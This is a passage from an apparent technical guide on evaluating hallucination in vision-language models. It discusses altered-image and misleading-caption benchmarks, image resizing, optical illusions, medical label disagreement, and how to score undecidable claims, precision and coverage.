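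FREAK's main score uses only altered images, so a model could raise it by favouring strange answers. But Yin and colleagues also asked a subset of the questions about the normal images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 90.3 per cent right on the normal images and 36.3 per cent on the altered ones. They don't report pair scores (the share of questions a model gets right for both images), but this model's must be between about 27 per cent (the sum of the two figures minus 100) and 36 per cent (the lower figure).

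The models registered some of the changes they got wrong. In those cases, replacing the normal image with the altered one raised the probability of the correct option more than that of the other options, but the expected answer remained the most likely. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered accuracy for most models. In over 70 per cent of the failures that Yin and colleagues traced, the model favoured a wrong option from the start and its reasoning reinforced the choice.

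### Separating expectation from poor perception

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may have relied on what it knows about dogs or failed to detect the fifth leg. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes in *DO-Bench* by varying the visibility of an object and the pressure to give a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues use 124 generated scenes, each with one unusual object present and a usual one edited out. They ask the model whether each object is there. To test perception, they crop the image around the unusual object, first with its neighbours and then almost alone. If the model says the object is absent from the full scene but reports it in the crop, it probably had trouble finding it.

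To test resistance to pressure, they keep the full image and add a sentence before the question. For the unusual object, the sentence is "I suspect there is no [object] in the image", and in stronger versions "suspect" becomes "believe" and then "am certain". For the missing object, the pressure is towards a false yes. They summarize the results in two scores:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − average percentage of denials in the two crops

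PriorRobust = 100 − average percentage of wrong answers across the levels of pressure

The second average covers both objects and four levels, from no added sentence to "I am certain". The first and last levels count half as much as the two between them.

| | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 85 |
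| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 91 |

InstructBLIP, an old open model, recognized the cropped objects as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but did very poorly under pressure. An accuracy score alone wouldn't show where the two models differed.

PerceptionAbility only uses objects that are present, so a model that always says yes would score 100, and some of InstructBLIP's 89 may come from a tendency to say yes. A model that always says yes would score 50 on PriorRobust, but InstructBLIP scored only 8, so it must mostly have been agreeing with the added sentence.

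That also shows a problem with the name PriorRobust. Most of this score measures deference to text, such as a user's claim that there is no umbrella in the picture, rather than the model's own expectation about where umbrellas belong. The questions without an added sentence test that expectation better, because only the scene suggests that the missing object should be there.

The basic idea still seems to work. With four InternVL2.5 models, cropping the image reduced the number of denials at every level of pressure, and more pressure increased the number for every crop. Evaluators should therefore consider that both the crop and the pressure may have contributed to a wrong denial.

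### Putting a sentence beside the image

In ordinary use, images often come with captions, search results or a user's description, any of which can be wrong. Lai and Huang tested how such text affects models' answers, using 499 AI-generated images of scenes that defy common sense and 499 ordinary photographs. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and three sentences, one false, one true and one irrelevant. For the AI-generated images, the false sentence supports the answer people would normally expect.

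The prompt that included a sentence also told the model to give priority to the image. Here is the accuracy on the strange images.

| | No text | False text | True text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 60.1% |

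GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in 92.0 per cent of cases, and in 89.0 per cent it both adopted the claim and was wrong about the image. False text also lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 64.0 to 39.1 per cent.

The other five models did better with false text than with none. The instruction to prioritize the image may explain some of this, since the prompt without text didn't include it. It can't explain why these models also did better with false text than with true text, because both conditions used the same instruction. A conflict between the false sentence and the image might make a model attend more closely to the image. Lai and Huang also say that nobody has separately checked the "true" sentences, so some may have been poor. The true-text results are therefore weak evidence that accurate captions do harm.

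Even GPT-5.1's sharp drop in accuracy depended on how the false text was worded. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with false text was 68.0 per cent instead of 7.9 per cent. Vaguer false sentences written by Gemini raised GPT-5.1's accuracy above its no-text level, to between 39 and 48 per cent. A single score for "resistance to misleading text" means little unless the evaluator also reports who wrote the text and how specific it was.

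### Failing to see, or deferring to the text

A wrong answer given alongside a false caption doesn't show that the caption caused the error, since the model might have been wrong anyway. Lai and Huang therefore split the task into two calls. In the first, the model receives only the image and the question, and describes what the image shows. In the second, it receives that description and the accompanying text, and gives a final answer.

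With this method, GPT-5.1 got 84.2 per cent right on the strange images with false text, so it could extract the necessary information from the image in most of the cases it had got wrong. To check that the gain didn't come only from using two calls, Lai and Huang repeated this with the text visible in the first call as well. Accuracy was 63.7 per cent, so hiding the text from the first call raised accuracy by about 20 points.

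Hiding the text doesn't help every model. Kimi K2.5 scored 58.8 per cent when the text was hidden from the first call and 64.0 per cent when it wasn't. Lai and Huang suggest that even a misleading sentence can help some models work out which part of a scene the question is about.

An evaluator can run a simpler version of this comparison on the edited photograph with the green bus. The model answers first without a caption, then in a new conversation with the caption "A red bus at a bus stop".

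| Answer without the caption | Answer with the caption | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | The model used the image and resisted the caption |
| Green | Red | It deferred to the caption |
| Red | Red | It relied on expectation, or couldn't make out the colour |

To investigate the last case, the evaluator can crop the image to the bus and ask again, or paint a blank wall the same green and ask about the wall. If the model names the wall's colour correctly, it can recognize the green, and its mistake about the bus probably came from expectation. One pair of answers can be a fluke, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with many images and colours.

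### Do the edits themselves confuse the models?

Editing software can leave blurred edges or odd lighting. These flaws might cause a model to fail, or make the test too easy by drawing attention to the altered part.

Several results suggest that editing flaws aren't the main cause of the failures. Wang and colleagues measured visible editing traces in their images and found no significant correlation between these traces and false reports of the missing objects in any of ten models. The same general trends appeared in a small set based on 50 real photographs. Yin and colleagues remade 114 of their questions with two other editing models. The accuracy of the three models they tested changed by less than five points, although 13 to 20 per cent of individual answers changed.

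The most convincing evidence comes from the flags and game boards that Vo and colleagues drew with code instead of an image generator. These images had no smudged edges that could explain the errors, yet the models were right only 9.3 per cent of the time on flags and 2.3 per cent on game boards.

These checks can miss some problems, such as an object that casts no shadow. An easy precaution is to make a control edit with the same software. If the evaluator repaints the red bus in a slightly different red and the model's answer changes, the editing itself is affecting the model's answers.

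### Do rare scenes matter?

Few people will ever photograph a five-legged dog, so a model that fails on such pictures may work well for almost everyone. This is a good reason not to read these scores as error rates in ordinary use. Lai and Huang likewise call their own benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs.

People often use images to find out whether something is unusual, such as whether a part is missing or a label has a misprint. A model that reports what is normally there will be right about most parts and labels but will miss the faulty ones.

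An altered scene can still look ordinary. *AutoHallusion* (2024), an automatic method for creating test images, can remove an object that usually appears alongside others in the scene. A desk without a keyboard is a fair test of whether a model reports keyboards just because it has recognized a desk. Similarly, a green bus is a fair test of whether a model reports a more common bus color just because it has recognized a bus.

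### Expectation can also help

Relying on expectation is sensible when an image is unclear. Suppose 90 per cent of buses are red and 10 per cent are green, and a blurred photograph is three times as likely to look the way it does if the bus is green rather than red. The odds of green to red are then 0.1 × 3 to 0.9, or 1 to 3, so "red" is still the better answer. If the photograph is clear enough to raise that factor from three to a thousand, the probability that the bus is green is about 99 per cent.

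A model that ignored expectations completely might therefore do well on altered images and worse on blurred ones. The altered-image test is fair only when the change is clear in the image the model receives. The undergraduates scored 86.7 per cent on FREAK, which suggests that most of its changes are clear. On Vo and colleagues' benchmark, people with limited time scored from about 45 to 96 per cent, so some of those images are hard for people too.

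Vo and colleagues have evidence that the extra legs were visible to the models. A simple classifier using the output of the models' vision encoders got the leg-counting task right 95.3 per cent of the time. The classifier might have picked up other traces of the editing, but the result makes it less likely that the extra legs were too small or blurred for the encoders to detect.

The same reasoning applies to captions. A caption may be more reliable than a dark or misleading photograph, in which case a model that always followed the image would be wrong. Lai and Huang accept this and suggest that a model could point out the conflict or ask for clarification. An evaluator who wants to encourage that should accept "The caption says red, but the bus looks green to me" as a correct answer.

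### Results for newer models

Of the studies here, *DO-Bench* tested the newest models. Gemini 3 Flash answered 88.5 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 85.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2 per cent. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, got 74.4 per cent. These scores are a large improvement on those of the older models, but the questions only ask whether an object is in the image.

Progress on counts and small details is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, has the best score on FREAK, and Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 showed the same kind of bias as the five models in their main test. None of these studies covers a model released since the spring of 2026, and progress has been so fast that the newest models may do much better. To check one, an evaluator can edit a few hundred images of the kind the model will be used on and score its answers to each original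 and its edited version as a pair.

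## When the image cannot settle the claim

The altered-image test uses facts that anyone can check in the photograph, such as the colour of the bus. Three of the 13 claims in the bus-stop answer, including the one about being late for work, could not be checked that way. The evaluator may need a better image, a clearer definition or evidence from outside the picture, depending on why the image cannot settle the claim.

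### What a photograph leaves out

A photograph can't show a cyclist hidden behind a bus, so the claim "There is nobody behind the bus" is undecidable from the image even if it is false. The photograph does support "Nobody is visible behind the bus." *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) is a benchmark built around this difference between being present and being visible. Each of its 100 scenes has two photographs that differ by one physical change, such as a step closer to a screen. The model labels a claim visibly true or visibly false, or abstains and gives a reason, such as a blocked view, an object outside the frame, poor light, or a property that no photograph could show.

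Evaluators can record why a claim is undecidable, because the remedy depends on the reason. A photograph from another angle could show what is behind a bus, and a closer one could make a sign readable, but neither would show what the passengers are thinking.

Sometimes the visible part of a scene is good evidence about the hidden part. If a box covers the middle of a grid of bottles, most people would infer how many bottles are behind it. *CAPTURe* (2025) tests whether models can count hidden objects by continuing a pattern like this. An evaluator can accept such a count as a reasonable inference, but should record it separately from a count of visible objects.

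A single photograph is weak evidence about distance and size. A toy bus close to the camera can cover as many pixels as a real one far away. If a bench covers part of the bus, the image can support the claim "The bus is behind the bench." Checking "The bus is 12 metres long" requires something of known size near the bus, and even then the image can support the claim only roughly.

The meaning of "left", "right" and "behind" depends on whose viewpoint the speaker takes. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ball that is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of it from a woman's, and to the right of it from the car's own. All three descriptions are correct, and English speakers usually choose the camera's viewpoint if nobody specifies one. Other languages have other conventions, but when Lee and colleagues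 tested models in 109 languages, the models tended to follow the English one.

An evaluator should add the viewpoint to every claim about position before judging it. "Her left hand" normally means a woman's own left, which is on the right of the picture if she faces the camera. If the answer doesn't make the viewpoint clear, it seems fair to mark the claim contradicted only if it is false from every reasonable viewpoint.

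Under an orange street lamp, a white bus can produce orange pixels, so "The bus is orange" can match the pixels but be wrong about the paint. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models gave identical colours different names depending on the object, as people do when they call a fox red. Comparing the model's word with the pixel values would therefore mark some acceptable descriptions as errors. It is better to ask whether an ordinary viewer would accept the word for that object in that light.

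A low sun could mean dawn or dusk, and an evaluator could tell which from the shadows only by knowing which way the camera was facing. Feelings are even harder to check. A photograph can show that a woman is smiling, but a viewer can only infer from the smile that she is happy. An evaluator can split a claim about her feelings into the visible sign, which the photograph can confirm or rule out, and the inferred state, which it usually can't.

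### Vague words

A sharper photograph of a teddy bear wouldn't settle whether it counts as a bear, because anyone can already see that it is a toy. Cases like this are part of why Neuhaus and Hein marked 13.8 per cent of POPE's "yes" labels as ambiguous.

*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of ambiguous questions about images, distinguishes questions whose meaning people disagree about from questions the picture doesn't contain the answer to. A checker can tell which problem they have by considering whether a definition or another photograph would end the disagreement.

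Wording seems to be involved in most disagreements. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) took about 45,000 questions to which ten people had given differing answers and asked five other people to explain the differences. They counted a reason if at least two of the five chose it, and a question could have several reasons.

| Reason for the different answers | Share of questions |
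|---|---|
| The question has more than one valid interpretation | 81.3% |
| The answers differ in detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing" | 72.9% |
| The answers are synonyms | 68.3% |
| Somebody answered a simple question carelessly | about 1.1% |

These people wrote their own answers, so synonyms caused more disagreement than they would among annotators choosing one of three verdicts. But the last row is useful for any evaluation. If two annotators disagree about a claim, carelessness is probably not the cause, so the evaluator should reread the claim before blaming either of them.

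The best remedy is to define troublesome words before judging starts. The evaluator should also judge the words the model wrote, not the nearest category in a dataset. "A teddy bear is on the bed" is plainly true even if nobody can decide whether the object counts as a bear. "A bear is on the bed" could alarm someone, and most annotators would reject it. If a case remains borderline, it would be unfair to hold the model to a strict definition it was never given, unless an ordinary reader would also assume that definition.

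### When the model received a different image

Sometimes an evaluator can settle a claim from an image but the model can't. Suppose a photograph of a bus timetable is 4000 × 3000 pixels, and its capital letters are 7 pixels tall. The evaluator opens the file and reads that the last bus leaves at 23:40, but the model's answer is 23:10.

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, provide the measurements needed to work out what happened. They tested models on random five-character codes printed in various sizes on a plain background. The last column of the table gives the text height at which a model read half the codes correctly, measured in the original image before any shrinking. Their test image was 4096 × 3072 pixels, close enough in size to the timetable photograph for a rough comparison.

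| Model and setting | Image the model receives | Height of the letters in it | Original height needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default setting | 4000 × 3000 | 7 pixels | 4 to 6 pixels |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, limit for newer models | 2212 × 1659 | 3.9 pixels | 6.5 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 1824 × 1368 | 3.2 pixels | 8.5 pixels |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, limit for older models | 1270 × 952 | 2.2 pixels | 9.9 pixels |

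The model would probably read the timetable more often than not in the first two rows and would probably fail in the last two, even though the photograph is the same. Despite its name, OpenAI's "high" setting makes the text harder to read than the default does.

To find the source of the error, the evaluator should look at the shrunken copy the model received. If the time is readable there, the model misread it. If it isn't, that copy cannot settle the claim, and the model's mistake was to state a time at all. This distinction doesn't matter to a user who missed the last bus, so an evaluation of the whole service should still count the wrong time as an error, while an evaluation of the model alone should record it differently.

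Models differ in how they respond to lost detail. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, sending each photograph first whole and then as an overview with up to nine enlarged pieces. They looked at the questions a model got right from the pieces but wrong from the whole. The two Claude models and the two Gemini models each said they couldn't tell on about half of these questions. But the Gemini models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 on 43 to 48 per cent of them, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for the Claude models.

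Shrinking can't explain all of these failures. Using the pieces also raised accuracy on photographs that Claude had received at full size, by 12.2 points for Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 points for Sonnet 5.5. So a wrong answer about a small object doesn't prove that the service removed it by shrinking the image.

Shrinking an image makes some claims much harder to check than others. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), a study of how well models recognize typography, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 12 points of accuracy when document images were reduced to a quarter of their width and height. Their recognition of font size fell to chance, but they still identified text colour more than 97 per cent of the time. An evaluator can therefore trust a verdict on a heading's colour even if the image sizes didn't match, but not a verdict on the small print.

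Part or all of an image may also never reach the model. Anthropic states that Claude uses only the first frame of an animation. If a bus first appears in the second frame, an evaluator who watches the whole animation would wrongly fault the model for not mentioning it. OpenAI rejects an image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after any resizing, and a 7680 × 4320 photograph needs 32,400. If a program ignores the error and sends the question alone, the model may describe a photograph it never received.

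PDF files are awkward because the service converts each page to an image, and Anthropic notes that the user doesn't control the image's size. The evaluator can avoid this by converting the pages first, checking that none is missing, and sending them as ordinary images. Heavy compression can also blur small letters, which is another reason to keep the exact file sent to the model.

### True of the picture, false of the world

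Even a clear picture may be poor evidence of what is true, so an answer can correctly describe what the picture shows and still be wrong about the world.

| Picture | Claim | Does the picture show it? | Is it so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement with actors at a bus stop | Two commuters are waiting for a bus | Yes | No, they are posing |
| A photograph with the red bus repainted by software | The bus is green | Yes | No, the real bus is red |
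| A generated image of a flooded high street | The high street has flooded | Yes | No, it never happened |
| A street photographed in 1995 | There is a bakery by the bus stop | Yes | No, it is now a bank |

Someone who wants a description for a photo album needs it to match the image, while a journalist checking a story needs it to be true of the world. The altered-image test measures whether an answer matches the image, so "green" counts as correct there.

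Evaluators can avoid ambiguity by stating in the question whether they are asking about the picture or the thing it shows. "What colour is this bus?" could be about either, but the evaluator can check the answer to "What colour is the bus in this picture?" against the image. Claims about the world need other evidence, such as the original file, the date of the photograph or a second source.

Charts are a special case because they often include the information needed to correct a misleading visual impression. Suppose a bar chart shows sales rising from 50 to 52, but its vertical axis starts at 49. The first bar is one unit tall and the second is three. "The second bar is three times as tall" is true of the picture, but "Sales tripled" is false, because the axis shows that they rose by only 4 per cent. The evaluator should therefore mark the second claim contradicted, not undecidable. If the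 underlying numbers were invented, though, the evaluator could not tell from the chart.

*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) found that shortened axes, upside-down axes and 3D effects mislead models as well as people. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 16,000 responses to 1,600 charts. Even the advanced models were often misled when the prompt didn't warn them. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) also reports significant weaknesses in 16 models. Newer models may read axes more carefully, but an evaluator who has the numbers behind a chart should still check claims against those numbers instead of relying on a model judge.

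### Optical illusions

In an optical illusion, what people see differs from what is drawn. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the best-known example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. It is fair to say that the top line looks longer to people, but false to say that it is longer.

A model can give the textbook answer to a line-length illusion without comparing the lines. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this with pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain no trick. In one, the two lines with arrowheads actually differ greatly in length. Another resembles the duck–rabbit drawing but shows only a duck. Ullman made one such picture for each of ten illusions, along with plainer control pictures, and showed them to eight models.

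The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a version of Gemini, treated most of the trick-free pictures as illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all. They also described some of the plain controls as illusions. Ten pictures are too few for a reliable error rate, but people found them so easy that the failures are hard to excuse.

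*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) reports a much larger test of newer models. Watanabe drew 300 images based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning on and off. The table shows how often the models gave the illusory answer to two kinds of question. In the second kind, the prompt already stated the truth, for example that the two lines were equal.

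| Model | "Which line is actually longer?" | "Even so, which line looks longer?" |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, reasoning off | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5, reasoning on | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reasoning off | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reasoning on | 0.6% | 87% |

Whether the question says "is" or "looks" changes the answer almost completely, so an evaluator who doesn't separate the two would get meaningless results. The phrase "even so" also invites the model to pick a side. Watanabe therefore reversed the misleading parts of some figures, so that the other line should look longer. When Sonnet with reasoning named a side, it picked the line that the illusion should make look longer 85 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the illusion had no effect. Its answers did depend on the drawing, although it could have learned from text how people describe such drawings.

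For five figures, the models gave the illusory answer even after Watanabe had removed what causes the illusion. One was the Kanizsa figure, in which notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When the notches face outwards, people no longer see a triangle, and there is still none drawn, but the models reported one 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

Watanabe's study doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem Ullman found. The models did well when one line was 10 per cent longer, but Watanabe included those differences only in pictures without the misleading parts. Ullman's test kept the arrowheads and made the lines unequal, as did some of the altered illusions on which the 2025 models in Vo and colleagues' study scored only 23.7 per cent.

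An evaluator can measure lengths and brightness from the pixels instead of judging them by eye, and should include some figures that look like familiar illusions but contain a real difference.

### Medical images

Only a specialist can check whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around a lung, and specialists often disagree. The X-ray may also not contain the answer. A shadow might be a tumour or an infection, and finding out which may take a biopsy, which examines a piece of the tissue, or months of following the patient. In pathology, the image is often of the biopsy itself, so the best available reference may be the judgement of a panel of pathologists.

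In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), Fytas, Selby and colleagues measured agreement between two consultant radiologists who labelled 650 X-rays without the patients' histories. Agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for fluid around the lungs but only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists read 500 X-rays from another dataset. All five agreed that atelectasis was present in 32 and absent in 200, but they disagreed on the rest, which was more than half.

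Some of this disagreement is about what the labels mean. *CheXthought* (2026) analysed 22,712 X-rays read by more than one person and found that unclear labels caused more disagreement than rare conditions did. "Pleural Other", which covers several conditions of the lining around the lungs, had a kappa of only 0.23. Readers tended to name the specific condition instead. The images themselves also cause disagreement. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked existing labels and disagreed on 47 of them. In 40 of those, one accepted the label and the other found nothing or couldn't make out the condition.

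To avoid paying radiologists to label images again, many datasets take their labels from the reports that doctors wrote at the time. Reports are easier to label consistently, and Fytas and colleagues found kappas of 0.80 to 0.94 between people reading the same reports. But that agreement is about what the report states, not about what the X-ray shows. When Fytas and colleagues compared the two sources across 12 conditions, they found large differences in both directions:

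- Of 794 findings that radiologists marked present in the images, 469 (59 per cent) were negative in the report labels.
- Of 618 findings marked present in the reports, 245 (40 per cent) were negative in the image labels.

A model that matched the image labels perfectly would have 469 of its 794 findings marked wrong if the evaluator scored it against the reports. Some of those findings may be missing from the reports because the doctor didn't think they mattered. Conversely, a doctor who knew that the patient had a fever could reasonably write "pneumonia" about a shadow that the image alone doesn't explain. Neither set of labels is definitive, and the choice between them can change which model ranks highest. For one group of models tested on atelectasis, the rankings under the two sets of labels had a correlation of only about 0.21.

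Reports also contain ordinary mistakes. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewing radiologists found at least one error in 15.4 per cent of the original reports and a critical error in 3.0 per cent. They often disagreed about which sentences needed correcting, so these rates are approximate.

Experts are still needed when a language model suggests the labels. In the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), most of the radiologists' votes went against the suggested labels in 61.9 per cent of 1,000 cases. The radiologists agreed fairly well with each other on many findings, with kappas above 0.7 for nine. But these kappas compare each radiologist with a majority list that included the radiologist's own vote, so they slightly overstate agreement.

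The evaluator should choose the reference separately for each kind of claim. A panel of radiologists can check "There is a white area in the lower left lung" against the image, but checking "The patient has pneumonia" also requires clinical evidence. If the model received no medical history, the panel should receive none either when the evaluator is judging what the model could have known. The no-image test still matters, because a text-only model outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays it never received.

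Individual verdicts are worth keeping here too. If three of five radiologists see a collapsed lung, a model that reports one hasn't made the same kind of mistake as a model that reports a broken rib none of the five can find.

### Count them as errors or set them aside?

Some claims will still be undecidable after all these checks. The evaluator can count them as errors or leave them out of the score, and this choice can change the score by more than the difference between two models. The bus-stop answer has 9 supported claims, 1 contradicted claim and 3 undecidable ones. It scores 69 per cent (9 of 13) if the undecidable claims count as errors and 90 per cent (9 of 10) if they are left out.

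Suppose the model adds that the two people are friends, that they dislike their jobs and that one has forgotten her keys. Counting undecidable claims as errors lowers the score to 9 out of 16, or 56 per cent. Setting them aside leaves it at 90 per cent, so the model can invent any number of such details about the passengers without penalty. This policy also encourages the verifier to mark a claim undecidable whenever it is difficult to check.

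Counting undecidable claims as errors discourages invention, but it also discourages useful inference. A model would score better if it didn't say that the people are waiting, even though this is probably true and most readers would find it helpful.

For general descriptions, it seems better to set undecidable claims aside and report their number next to the score. A reader can then see, for example, that 90 per cent of the checkable claims were right and that the model made three claims it couldn't support. If people will act on the answer, as with a medical report or an insurance claim, it is safer to count undecidable claims as errors when the model states them without hedging. Hedged statements stay on their separate list in both cases.

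When the image can't answer a user's question, the model should say so, and the scoring rule needs to reward that. Tripathi's main score gives 0.25 points for abstaining, nothing for a wrong answer, and the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, for a right one. A model that guesses between true and false at random and always states full confidence would average 0.5, twice what it would get for abstaining. The main score also leaves out questions where abstaining is correct, so it can penalize excessive caution but does little to reward honesty about what the image doesn't show.

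A rule that subtracts points for wrong answers works better. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of training-free ways to make models abstain, uses another option, "dual accuracy", for paired questions. A model gets credit only if it correctly answers the solvable question in a pair and declines the unsolvable one, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

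It is difficult for a model both to answer the questions an image can settle and to abstain on those it cannot. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models and multi-agent systems on 2,079 items, and none exceeded 65 per cent accuracy on both the answerable and the unanswerable ones.

The unanswerable questions also need checking for accidental clues. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a benchmark whose builders made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier given only the images could identify the unanswerable cases more than 99 per cent of the time. A model could therefore score well by declining whenever it finds a blank cell. The paper also points out that asking a model whether a question is answerable doesn't test whether it would decline unprompted. The evaluator should ask the question as an ordinary user would, without hinting that it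 may have no answer.

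## Turning verdicts into a score

The bus-stop answer's two possible scores, 90 and 69 per cent, come from two formulas:

claim precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + contradicted claims)

supported share = supported claims ÷ all asserted claims

Claim precision is better for comparing how accurately two models describe what is visible, because guesses about the passengers' jobs don't affect it. The supported share is more useful to someone who will rely on the text without seeing the photograph, such as a blind user. An evaluator can give readers both by reporting claim precision with the share of claims that can be judged from the image, since multiplying the two gives the supported share. Here, 10 of the 13 claims, or 77 per cent, can be judged from the image, and 90 per cent of 77 per cent is 69 per cent.

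The score for a whole set of images also depends on how the evaluator combines the answers. Suppose one answer makes 2 claims, another makes 20, and each answer contains one error. Averaging the two error rates (50 and 5 per cent) gives 27.5 per cent. Pooling the claims gives 2 errors in 22, or 9 per cent. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the AMBER benchmark averages over answers, while CHAIR on COCO pools all the mentions. Two "CHAIR" scores can therefore differ even if every verdict is the same.

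### Coverage

To stop a model from scoring well by writing only "a street", the evaluator also measures *coverage*:

coverage = listed facts that the answer reports ÷ all listed facts

Someone has to write the list by looking at the image, preferably before reading any answers. Suppose the list for the bus stop has 12 facts: the nine the answer got right, plus the facts that there are two people, that a bicycle is behind the glass, and that the scene is a street. The answer covers nine of the 12, because it hedged its claim about the bicycle and the evaluator keeps that claim separate.

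Precision and coverage can be combined into one score by using coverage in place of recall in either POPE's F1 or THRONE's F₀.₅, which gives precision more weight. Here are both scores for four captions of the photograph.

| Caption | Precision | Coverage | F1 | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A street." | 1/1 = 100% | 1/12 = 8% | 15% | 31% |
| "A red bus at a bus stop." | 3/3 = 100% | 3/12 = 25% | 40% | 63% |
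| The bus-stop answer | 9/10 = 90% | 9/12 = 75% | 82% | 87% |
| The same answer with eight invented objects added | 9/18 = 50% | 9/12 = 75% | 60% | 54% |

The bus-stop answer comes first on both combined scores, which seems right. But F1 also ranks the caption with eight invented objects above the short, entirely correct one, and F₀.₅ reverses that order. No formula can determine how many true details make up for one invented object, so the evaluator should print precision and coverage next to any combined score.

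High coverage isn't always the goal. If a user asks for a brief caption, leaving out the bench is not a fault. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, and make the questioner responsible for coverage instead of the model being tested. Their automated examiner holds several conversations about each image, each with a different purpose, so that the questions together cover most of what the image shows.

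### What two benchmarks found

For *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had annotators list every visible object in 1,004 images, including backgrounds such as the floor. Models received the prompt "Describe this image." A program then extracted the nouns from each description and compared them with the list. These are the results for four of the nine models.

| Model | Mentioned objects that are absent | Answers with an absent object | Coverage |
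|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 23.6% | 57.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 65.3% | 63.0% |

GPT-4V had the lowest error rate per object, but its answers were more likely to contain an error than CogVLM's or Qwen-VL's, presumably because it mentioned more objects per answer. The benchmark's overall score combines the error rate per object with the results of yes/no questions and leaves out coverage. Qwen-VL came second overall despite having the lowest coverage of the nine models.

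*VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended coverage to colours, counts and relations, using 211 annotated images. GPT-4 extracts the details from each description and matches them to the annotations. A vaguer term, such as "red clothes" for a red dress, counts towards faithfulness (the paper's name for precision) but not towards coverage. Emu2 was the most faithful of ten models, at 75.0 per cent, but covered only 8.1 per cent of the annotated details. GPT-4V covered the most, at 28.0 per cent, with a faithfulness of 54.6 per cent.

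GPT-4V was the least faithful of the ten models on objects alone, although on AMBER it had invented the smallest share of the objects it mentioned. The matching rules probably explain much of the difference. AMBER ignores any noun outside its list of 337 objects, while VALOR-Eval counts an extracted object as unfaithful if it matches nothing in the annotations. VALOR-Eval's rule can penalise a model that mentions many things, because the annotators may have missed some of them. In a check on 20 COCO images, GPT-4V scored as the most faithful of three models under CHAIR (79.3 per cent) and the least faithful under VALOR-Eval's matching (69.7 per cent). The sample is very small and all these models are old, but the check shows that the choice of matching rule can reverse a ranking.

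### Longer answers contain more errors

An answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, 19 per cent of four-claim answers contain an error, compared with 64 per cent of twenty-claim answers.

The error rate per claim also tends to rise as an answer goes on. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) measured this in 4,989 claims from 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions.

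| Position of the claim | First | Second | Third | Fourth or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object mentions that are hallucinated | 4.1% | 6.8% | 9.7% | 17.9% |
| Claims naming objects that include a hallucinated one | 6.7% | 10.5% | 13.6% | 19.9% |

At the rates in the second row, a two-claim caption would have an average error rate of 8.6 per cent and a six-claim caption 15.1 per cent, although the same model wrote both. Some of the rise may come from the images. The captions averaged only 3.3 claims, so the last column is based on the longer ones, which may describe busier scenes.

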